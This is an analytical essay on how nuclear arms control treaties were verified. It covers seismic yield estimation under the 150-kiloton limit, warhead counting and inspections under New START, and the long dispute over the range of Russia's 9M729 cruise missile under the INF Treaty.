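The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Richard Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the proposal to 150 because the secretary of defense insisted on at least that much. Seismologists outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Even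 an accurate reading a little above 150 kilotons would therefore not have proved a violation.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They average the body-wave magnitudes that many stations have measured, then convert the average with a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known size:

mb = a + b log10(Y)

Here mb is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site, and b is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Solving for the yield gives:

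Y = 10^((mb − a) / b)

A small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. If b is 0.75, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimate by more than a third.

The value of a depends on geology. P waves from a test travel down through the upper mantle, the layer of rock beneath the crust, and back up to distant stations. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more of the waves' energy. The mantle under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so a bomb there produces a stronger signal than the same bomb in Nevada.

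Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula for each site, and the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a slightly different pair. For a magnitude of 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, the first formula gives (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, and 10^2.2 is about 160 kilotons. The others work the same way:

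| Site and source | a | b | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk, Khalturin and colleagues | 4.45 | 0.75 | about 160 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk, National Academies | 4.45 | 0.77 | about 140 kilotons |
| Nevada, Khalturin and colleagues | 3.92 | 0.81 | about 490 kilotons |
| Nevada, National Academies | 3.87 | 0.86 | about 390 kilotons |

An analyst who applied a Nevada formula to a Soviet test would therefore report a gross violation when the violation was small or nonexistent. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the constant a. Lowering a from 4.45 to 4.05 while keeping b at 0.75 would raise the estimate from about 160 kilotons to about 540. Even the two Semipalatinsk formulas put the same explosion on opposite sides of the limit.

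American scientists had anticipated the problem. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb, Longshot, on an Alaskan island where the underlying rock transmits seismic waves well. When analysts used the Nevada formula to estimate the yield from the seismic magnitude, they got 300 kilotons.

### The accusations against Moscow

The two countries began to observe the limit in April 1976, though neither had ratified it. The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed correcting for geology. But it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

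The United States kept its own constants secret, but we can use published ones to make a rough estimate of the error from applying only half the correction between the two test sites. By the formulas in Khalturin and colleagues, a 150-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of 6.08 at Semipalatinsk and 5.68 in Nevada, so the full correction is 0.4. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 before using the Nevada formula would estimate about 265 kilotons for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons, and about 180 for one of 100.

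Some critics considered the correction itself a scandal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons legal on paper. People are right to be suspicious when a government changes its method and an apparent violation disappears, but Longshot had shown the need for a correction eleven years before the limit took effect. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed false claims of Soviet cheating on the neglect of geology. Seismologists who corrected for geology found that the seven largest Soviet tests at the eastern Kazakh site between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. Weapons designers would produce that pattern if they tested right up to a limit they meant to respect.

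Officials also told Congress that the method was accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been 300. This was misleading. If the true yield is 150 kilotons, a factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95 per cent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300, and more than half between 118 and 190. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. A government that cheats also cannot choose the direction of the error, so its 200-kiloton test might be measured at 250.

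Over a series of tests, random errors like these mostly cancel, so averaging the estimates would reveal a country that repeatedly exceeded the limit. An error in *a* pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. The half-sized correction was therefore a more serious problem than the factor of two, which got most of the attention.

Hafemeister (2005) recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that an American interagency committee split three to three in 1987 over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the secretary of defense thought it had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. They all had the same seismograms but disagreed about the size of the geological correction. Ronald Reagan broke the tie and charged Moscow with a "likely" violation.

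In June 1988 a congressional committee asked the director of the arms control agency, William Burns, to explain this finding. He replied that the United States wanted to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". This reasoning treats the weakness of the evidence as evidence of guilt, so the Soviets could not have rebutted the finding however small they kept their tests.

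### Measuring the same explosions

More data could shrink both kinds of error. Surface waves and a regional wave called Lg, which travels through the crust, give estimates whose random errors are independent of those in P waves. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combination is accurate to within:

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The error in *a* has to be corrected differently, by recording an explosion of known yield at the same site.

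The 1974 agreement required the parties to exchange the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area, but only after they had ratified it. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, and several senators said one reason was that the United States could not measure Soviet tests well enough. Their doubts delayed the exchange until June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect, even though the data would have reduced those doubts.

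By then Reagan was asking for new verification terms based on an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder measures how quickly it shortens. A bigger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so engineers can calculate the yield from the speed. Moscow preferred seismic measurement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the two governments settled the argument by agreeing to try both methods in two explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons.

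In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists brought their instruments to an American test in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Van der Vink and Paine recount that press reports put the CORRTEX readings for the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150, while the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. American officials replied that the yield was clearly below the limit. They were probably right, since the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX was about 30 per cent, but they were relying on measurement error, for which they had made little allowance when judging Soviet tests.

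Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the cable method would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurement. At a depth of about 700 metres, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also requires a hole next to the bomb, so it can't be used to measure secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that colleagues who wanted to slow progress towards a complete test ban regarded such limitations as virtues. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, likewise thinks that the accusations served to relieve pressure for a complete ban. He was on the losing side of the 1987 split, but Gaffney did not advocate a ban, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

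The joint experiment gave the United States an on-site measurement of a Soviet explosion, which seismologists had long wanted. Moscow also supplied the yields of five earlier tests. In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and ratification followed on 11 December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

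Relations between the two countries were improving quickly in those years, so the measurements alone don't account for the government's change of position. Hafemeister thinks the on-site readings were needed to change it, but should not have been, because geophysicists had already found the right correction.

Outsiders saw less of the evidence than the governments did. The United States refused to publish the Soviet yields, although Moscow had no objection, according to a sworn statement in a later lawsuit. Independent scientists had to rely on a Soviet journal article that listed the yields of many past tests. Four of those tests had usable Lg recordings from an array in Norway, and the seismic estimates agreed with the published yields to within 30 per cent. Four tests are a small sample, but this agreement would be unlikely if the Soviet figures were invented. A later reanalysis, *Seismic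 Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), also reports a very good fit with yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

### How New START counted weapons

The parties to New START told each other how many weapons they had and let each other check, so they did not need a magnitude formula. They exchanged full data twice a year, gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, and notified each other when one moved. An inspector could look up a missile in the declared list and see whether it was where it should be.

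The parties also had to agree on what to count. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), a deployed missile counted as the number of warheads actually on it, while a deployed bomber counted as one, however many weapons it could carry. A party could therefore meet the 1,550-warhead ceiling with well over 1,550 weapons available for use. The START I treaty of 1991 attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes the switch to actual numbers as a significant improvement.

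The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, judges that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence by national technical means, such as satellites. Warheads are harder to count because they sit under the missile's nose cone, where satellites can't see them, so checking their number required inspectors to visit.

Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight more to sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first restricted movements and told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile. Under the inspection annex that NTI reproduces, they could read its identifier, which the hosts had to make visible. The hosts exposed the front of the missile, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the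 inspectors checked that the number of covered objects matched the number declared.

The covers that hid a warhead's design might also hide an extra warhead. Negotiators had dealt with this problem under START I by specifying the dimensions of the cover for Russia's SS-25 missile to the centimetre. According to the Department of Defense, the parties also used additional measurements, visual checks and seals to confirm that the hosts had fitted the cover as agreed.

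The hosts declared their numbers before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, so a false declaration risked detection. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead and inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. After two years it would be 88 per cent. If an inspector found five warheads on a missile declared to carry four, there would have been no margin of error to dispute.

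### The converted launchers

The longest dispute about New START's numerical limits concerned weapons that the United States had stopped counting. In 2017 it reported 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, exactly the maximum. According to *New START Data* (Kristensen, 2017), the United States reached that number by removing the nuclear role from some bombers and reducing the number of launch tubes on its Ohio-class submarines. Under the treaty, converted launchers and bombers no longer counted toward the limit.

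In February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry objected, in a statement carried by TASS, that the United States had excluded 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers from its count after converting them in a way that Russia could not confirm. Counting those 97 would put the American total at 897, well over the limit. The United States replied that it was in full compliance and stood by its conversion procedures, according to Worthy News' *Russia Raises Concerns Over U.S. Implementation of Arms Control Treaty* (2021).

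Both governments used the same figures, 56 and 41. They disagreed about whether the converted launchers and bombers could still be used to deliver nuclear weapons, so a dispute over a stock limit had become a dispute over capability. Russia also made two versions of its complaint. In its 2018 statement, it said it could not confirm that the launchers and bombers were incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. According to Interfax, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told a Russian journal that Russia could not verify that the conversion was irreversible. Irreversibility is a stricter test, because a launcher that cannot fire a missile today might still be repairable in a few months.

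Estimates of the danger varied too. Ryabkov said in 2019 that the converted systems could carry 1,286 warheads in the worst case, according to MPR News (2019), while Interfax reported his figure as up to 2,000. Both figures describe potential capacity rather than deployed warheads. The concern was still plausible. In July 2024, reporters were asking Ryabkov about the possible return of B-52H bombers to a nuclear role, according to TASS's *Russia assumes US will continue nuclear escalation, to plan accordingly* (2024). The parties could have tried to agree on a conversion method that left visible proof. They discussed the matter for years in the treaty's consultative commission but never settled it.

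### Russia's refusal to allow a count

Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It argued that American sanctions made them too difficult to carry out, according to JURIST's *Russia not resuming New START inspections despite renewed US treaty violation claims* (2023). In November 2022, Russia called off a meeting of the consultative commission in Egypt and declined to set a new date.

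On 31 January 2023 the State Department formally found Russia in noncompliance for refusing inspections. It expressed only a concern about the number of warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* notes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier that year was not militarily significant.

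The United States could show that Russia was blocking inspections by requesting one and being refused, but showing that Russia had too many warheads would have required counting them or estimating their number from outside. Russia did not dispute that it had turned inspectors away, but it said this was not a violation and blamed American conduct.

Vladimir Putin went further on 21 February and suspended the treaty. New START had no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* points out. But general treaty law allows a state to suspend a bilateral treaty if the other party has committed a material breach, and the Russian foreign ministry said that month that the United States had done so, citing the converted launchers and bombers among its grievances. Neither side could prove its case about the conversions, so the dispute stayed open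 and gave Russia a legal argument for openly suspending the treaty. It was not a strong argument, because Russia had been making the complaint since 2018 and had still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021.

Russia stopped sending notifications within a month, and the United States gradually came to know less about Russia's forces. In a report covering the period to July 2023, the State Department saw no significant Russian activity above the limits but warned that its confidence would diminish, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. By January 2025, the department could no longer give totals for Russia's forces (State Department 2025). In the same report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, it expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024,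 but said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of that year. Inspections would have been most useful for checking for such a small excess.

Donald Trump was less careful when the treaty expired in February 2026, saying it was "being grossly violated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). That fairly describes what Russia had done to inspections and data exchanges, but his own government's public reports do not support the claim about warhead numbers.

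Trump never formally answered Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year (Reuters, *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

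### Weapons outside the declaration

Even when inspections were running, they covered declared sites. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* gave inspectors the right to confirm that a site held the declared number of items and no others, but that right ended at the site's boundary. Identifiers could not expose a hidden missile either, because a party hiding a missile would not list it.

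START I also allowed inspections of suspect sites. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* complains that little of the older treaty's verification survived relatively intact in New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists is right that New START gave better information about warheads on declared missiles, but the complaint concerns weapons that might exist undeclared. This gap was tolerable for large missiles because satellites could watch for silos, submarines and bombers. Satellites are less useful for finding smaller, more portable items, which matters for any limit on AI chips.

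By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated, under American inspection, all 1,846 of its declared missiles of the ranges forbidden by the INF Treaty. But it had not declared 72 SS-23 missiles that it said it had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. None of these countries was a party to the treaty, and inspectors were not looking there. The United States first learned of the 72 missiles in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. It later accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith and of a "probable" violation, though Hafemeister notes that American negotiators had avoided asking about such arrangements, partly because West Germany had similar missiles of its own.

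## The 9M729 missile: a long dispute over range

The INF Treaty survived the discovery of the undeclared SS-23s. Its last and longest dispute was over the 9M729, a truck-launched cruise missile that Russia developed later. Russia puts the missile's maximum range at 480 kilometres, just below the range the treaty banned. Western analysts have estimated between about 1,700 and 2,500 kilometres. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement while the treaty was in force.

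### The range rule and its exception

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc. A cruise missile flies like an aircraft, with wings and a running engine, and can turn on the way. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) defines their ranges differently. Under Article VII(4), the range of a new ballistic missile is the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it. The range of a new cruise missile is the greatest distance it could cover in normal flight before running out of fuel, measured along its path over the ground.

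A country could therefore say truthfully that its cruise missile had never flown 500 kilometres and still be in breach. The stricter rule makes sense because a cruise missile can come down with half its fuel unused, and the distance it can cover also depends on its altitude and route. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a detailed history of the dispute, points out that observers would be unlikely to learn a missile's maximum range from a single flight and would also need estimates of its weight and fuel capacity.

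The ban on ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, in Articles I and VI, covered only ground-launched missiles. Missiles for ships and aircraft remained legal at any range. Engineers may prefer to test a naval missile from land, because that is cheaper than using a ship and makes it simpler to collect data. Article VII(11) allowed this on four conditions:

- the missile is not one "to be used in a ground-based mode";
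- the launch takes place at a test site;
- the launcher is a fixed one that serves only for tests;
- the launcher looks different from those used for ground-launched cruise missiles.

A satellite can photograph a launcher and a test site, but the first condition depends on the owner's plans for the missile, which images can't show.

Under Article VII(8), once a launcher had held or fired a forbidden missile, every launcher of the same type was forbidden too. This mattered to Russia because the 9M729 belongs to the Iskander-M family of short-range army missiles. Mizin (2018), in *Saving the INF Treaty*, notes that if Russia had tested the new missile from an Iskander-M launcher, it should have had to destroy all launchers of that type. According to TASS, Russia later said that it had built a special launcher for the 9M729 that carries four missiles instead of the older launcher's two. If the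 special launcher counted as a separate type, the ban would not have extended to the other Iskander launchers.

### Two kinds of test that each looked legal

The United States explained its case in public only on 30 November 2018, more than four years after making the accusation. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* says that the Russian design bureau Novator probably began secret work on the missile by the mid-2000s, and that tests started late in that decade and finished by 2015. By this account, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres.

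Seen alone, the long flights could pass for tests of a naval missile, which Russia was free to test in this way, and the short flights for tests of a short-range army missile, which was also legal. To establish the breach, an analyst had to show that the same type of missile flew in both. Novator was developing similar missiles at the time, and Coats thought Russia was counting on those programmes, which used the same test site, to hide this one.

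The disguise may have been very good. The specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2015) had already argued that the 9M729 and the 3M14, a naval missile of the Kalibr family, probably look identical from the outside. If so, even a sharp photograph of the fixed launcher would not have shown which missile was on it.

The long flights alone violated the treaty if Russia already intended to launch the missile from land, but outside observers could not have been sure of that in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known of the tests since 2008 but had assumed the missile might be for ships or aircraft. It learned only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched.

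Coats did not say how American analysts concluded that both kinds of test used the same missile. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, in The Insider's *With neighbors like these* (2025), infers from American statements that the analysts used satellite images and telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. The American account depends most on this conclusion, which is also the part with the least public evidence.

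### From first suspicion to withdrawal

The tests took place at Kapustin Yar, a missile range in south-western Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration mentioned its concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether officials had held the matter back to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010. Gottemoeller gives a less cynical explanation, that analysts needed several tests before they could identify the missile. Her account does not explain why the administration waited from late 2011 until May 2013 to raise its concerns with Moscow.

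In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin about it. The published finding did not include the missile's name, the date of the offence or any evidence. The two governments met that September but made no progress. A year later, the press reported another test, in which the missile flew no more than 500 kilometres.

The United States then turned to the treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, which met in November 2016. Each side complained about the other, and neither gave way. Russia reportedly deployed the missile the following month, and the American general Paul Selva confirmed to Congress in March 2017 that it had done so.

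CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported that Christopher Ford, a White House official, gave the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in a speech on 29 November 2017. Until then, according to Coats, Russia had not acknowledged that the missile existed. Russia now acknowledged the missile but said its range was legal.

The commission met again in Geneva in mid-December. Mizin reports that the Americans gave the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch, and that the Russians defended the tests under Article VII(11). If he is right, the defence was odd, because the exception did not cover missiles meant for use on land, and Russia itself described the 9M729 as an upgraded army missile. The defence works only if a different missile was on the fixed launcher. Coats, however, said that Russia had refused to answer any questions about those flights.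 Mizin attributes his account only to "available information", so it is weak evidence.

Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing both Russia's missile and China's absence from the treaty. On 26 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. He also complained that Washington had supplied no objective data on the alleged tests, according to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018). The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* reports that he said Russia had almost finished answering the latest American questions when Trump made his announcement.

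Coats published his account four days after Ryabkov spoke. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, with the support of NATO's foreign ministers. Russia displayed the missile's launch canister on 23 January 2019. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, both governments suspended their participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) judges that neither government had made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement.

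### What Washington knew and what others could check

The five questions that any accuser has to answer show how far private certainty had run ahead of public proof by January 2019.

| Question | American position | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Did something happen? | Russia flew the missile well over 500 km | Nothing: no public record of the long flights |
| What was it? | The same missile as in the short flights from a mobile launcher | The missile's name, but no evidence linking the tests |
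| Who did it? | Russia | Not in dispute |
| Does it cross the legal line? | Yes, though officials gave no exact range | Russia's claim of 480 km and estimates from the design |
| Can the evidence be shown to others? | In part, to Russia and to allies | Official statements about the evidence |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014), published the day after the first public accusation, warned that the lack of detail would leave people guessing and let Russia dismiss the charge as unsubstantiated. It guessed that the missile was the Iskander's existing cruise missile, but Gottemoeller ruled that out a few months later. Others suspected a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, or thought that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher.

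The last of these theories would have made the offence much less serious, more like carelessness than the development of a new class of weapon. As late as February 2017, Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2017) that he was fairly confident the violation was not blatant or deliberate. Arms Control Wonk had argued the opposite, noting that the missile had an army designation and its own launcher. It added that the 1987 treaty had obliged the United States to destroy its Gryphon, the ground-launched version of the naval Tomahawk, so converting a naval missile for use on land was exactly what the negotiators had meant to stop.

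Mizin complains that Washington was inconsistent, pointing first to one missile, then to another and finally to the 9M729. That is mostly unfair, since journalists and analysts made the early guesses and American officials corrected some of them. But officials added to the confusion. In 2015 Gottemoeller said that Russia had flight-tested the missile to banned ranges "as a ground-launched cruise-missile system", which sounds like a long flight from a truck. Coats later said that the long flights had come from a fixed launcher. Both statements can be true, because the treaty's definition of a ground launcher includes fixed ones, but few readers in 2015 would have guessed that the launcher was fixed.

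*Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, a 2018 commentary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argued that Russia needs a landing area in Kazakhstan, about 2,000 kilometres away, to test longer-range missiles from Kapustin Yar, and that there was no public information about such flights. This would be a good objection if the 9M729 were a ballistic missile, but it is a cruise missile, which can fly a winding course and land much closer to its launch point. The treaty counts the length of that course.

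The US government had a reason to withhold details. Coats said Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. If Russian engineers had learned how American analysts matched the two kinds of test, they could have hidden the next programme better.

This reason justifies withholding the methods much better than it justifies withholding the basic facts. By 2017 the United States had told Russia the designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved, and the coordinates of the tests. Russia therefore knew more about the case against it than the public did. Publishing the same facts might have shown other countries, such as China, what American sensors can do, but it would have told Moscow little. When Washington published the missile's name, Moscow stopped denying that the missile existed. An earlier release could probably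 have narrowed the argument several years sooner.

NATO's support is some evidence for the American accusation, because the allies had received briefings that outsiders had not. Two American administrations that disagreed about much else also reached the same conclusion. But much of what the allies knew came from American intelligence, so their agreement is not an independent finding.

### Russia's counter-charges

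Russia responded with three accusations of its own, which the Congressional Research Service describes. The Pentagon had reviewed all three of the US programmes in question and found them legal.

One accusation concerned the target rockets that the United States uses to test missile defences. Some, such as the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States called the Hera a research booster, not a weapon. Article VII(12) allowed research boosters of this range, with conditions on their stages, number and launch sites, so this dispute depended on details that experts could have checked.

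Another complaint concerned armed drones such as the Reaper. The treaty defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and bans those that deliver weapons, launch from the ground and have a prohibited range. An armed drone fits this description fairly well. The negotiators evidently did not have such drones in mind in 1987, and the definition makes no exception for vehicles that return after a mission, which is the natural way to distinguish a drone from a missile.

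Russia cared most about the launchers in Romania, where an American missile-defence base became operational in 2016. The base's interceptors sit in Mk-41 launchers, which are essentially the same as those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Russia argued that the base could therefore launch Tomahawks from land. The United States replied that the Romanian version was visibly different from the one on ships and could not launch them.

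The wording of the treaty seems to favour the United States here. Under Articles VII(7) and VII(8), a launcher's status depends on what it has held, fired or been tested with, and a Tomahawk fired from a ship is not a ground-launched missile. Russia objected to what the launchers could do, but it had no right to inspect them because inspections had ended in 2001. Its position resembled the American one on the 9M729, except that Washington claimed to have seen the forbidden flights.

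These three charges had no bearing on whether the 9M729 was legal, but they gave Russia something to bargain with. SIPRI suggested a single exchange of visits, in which Americans would see the missile units at Kapustin Yar and Elanskiy and Russians would see the missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland.

### The offer and the display of January 2019

Russia made a similar proposal in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, Russia would show the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, and the United States would do the same for the launchers in Romania. The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could travel and that Russia had to destroy it.

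She was right about simply looking at a missile, but inspectors could have learned a lot by measuring its tank and how fast its engine burns fuel. They could also have measured range as the treaty defines it, by having a missile flown until its fuel ran out, much as the two countries had jointly measured nuclear explosions in 1988. Russia might have tried to substitute a missile with a smaller tank, but inspectors could have guarded against this by picking one at random from a unit in the field, as they did under New START.

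Eight days after the Geneva meeting, Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to a park outside Moscow. They saw the launcher and a canister, but the missile appeared only on slides, according to The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019). NATO governments sent nobody. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the commander of Russia's missile and artillery troops, said that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than its treaty-compliant predecessor, the 9M728. He said that the extra length held a bigger warhead and better guidance, and that the extra weight cut the range by 10 kilometres, to 480. TASS reported his claim that a 2017 exercise had confirmed this range.

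An exercise could confirm only that the missile flies at least that far. A closed canister reveals nothing about the tank.

Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, thought the briefing more informative than American officials allowed. He pointed to another statement by the general, that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, except intercontinental missiles, had flown less than the treaty limit. This appears to contradict Coats directly. Podvig saw one way both could be literally true, which was that the table on the Russian slide did not include naval missiles, so Russia might have left out any flight it had recorded as a naval test. He ruled out a launch from another site because Coats had said that Russia tested the missiles from the same place.

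Podvig wanted the United States to say plainly that the general's statement was false or explain what it left out, though he did not expect Washington to do so. This would have been an easy way to strengthen the American case, since Russia already had the coordinates. American officials correctly objected that a static display could not show how far a missile flies, but that objection did not address the general's statement about the tests.

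### Evidence from the design and from the war in Ukraine

Outsiders could also estimate the range from the missile's size. Steven Pifer, an arms control expert at the Brookings Institution, had once put it at 2,000 kilometres, though he told DW that this was "just an estimate" (*Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*). He also doubted that Russia would break a treaty to gain a few kilometres beyond 500.

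Hoffmann published a fuller calculation in 2025, based largely on Russia's own figures. He took the missile to be 6.73 metres long and 51.3 centimetres across, subtracted the parts that cannot hold fuel, and arrived at a tank of about 433 litres. He assumed a dense missile fuel and the engine used in the Kalibr family, running at 60 per cent of full thrust:

fuel = 433 litres × 0.94 kilograms per litre = 407 kilograms

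consumption = 314 kilograms an hour at full thrust × 0.6 = 188 kilograms an hour

range = (407 / 188) hours × 800 kilometres an hour = about 1,730 kilometres

Several of these inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the Russian figure to be right. Halving the fuel and raising consumption by half would still give a range of about 575 kilometres. The range would fall to 500 kilometres only if the missile carried less than 120 kilograms of fuel, under a third of Hoffmann's estimate. Hoffmann finds the tank shown in Russia's drawings implausibly small for a missile of this size.

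Hoffmann's method also implicates the 9M728, which the United States never called a violation. If the 9M729's additional 53 centimetres held only fuel, they would account for about 400 kilometres of range, leaving the older missile with more than 1,300. He accepts that the 9M728 may also have been illegal, and suspects that the United States did not object because Russia never flew it beyond 500 kilometres. Either American analysts had better data showing that the 9M728 complied, or in practice they judged missiles by the flights they saw, although the treaty required them to judge cruise missiles by capability.

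Russia published the difference in length in January 2019, so analysts could have made much the same calculation before the treaty ended. But they could not have checked the American account of the tests, which Hoffmann concedes is still impossible to verify from open sources.

More direct evidence came from Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported that the Ukrainian foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia was attacking his country with the 9M729. A senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022. A military source told Reuters that one missile fired on 5 October 2025 had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

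Reuters could not check that distance, but it examined photographs of debris from Lapaiivka, a village in western Ukraine where an attack on the same day killed four people. Two fragments bore the marking 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, reviewed the pictures with other analysts and found that the engine, its panelling and a tube of cabling matched what he expected of the missile. The matching parts are stronger evidence than the markings, which are easy to forge, because Ukraine has an interest in the claim being believed.

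Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so if the missile came from Russia, it flew further than the treaty had allowed. A launch from Belarus, which is much closer, would weaken this inference, but it would also contradict the Ukrainian figure of 1,200 kilometres.

Russia did not violate the INF Treaty by firing these missiles in 2025, because the treaty had ended in 2019. Its engineers could have enlarged the fuel tank or fitted a lighter warhead after that, so the 2025 flights do not strictly prove what the missile could do in 2018. Hoffmann's calculation suggests they did not need to redesign it, because the missile Russia described in January 2019 already had room for enough fuel. Together, the flights and the calculation make it very likely that the 9M729 had a forbidden range while the treaty was in force. Under Articles I and VI, possessing or producing such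 a missile was a breach even if Russia had never flown it beyond 500 kilometres.

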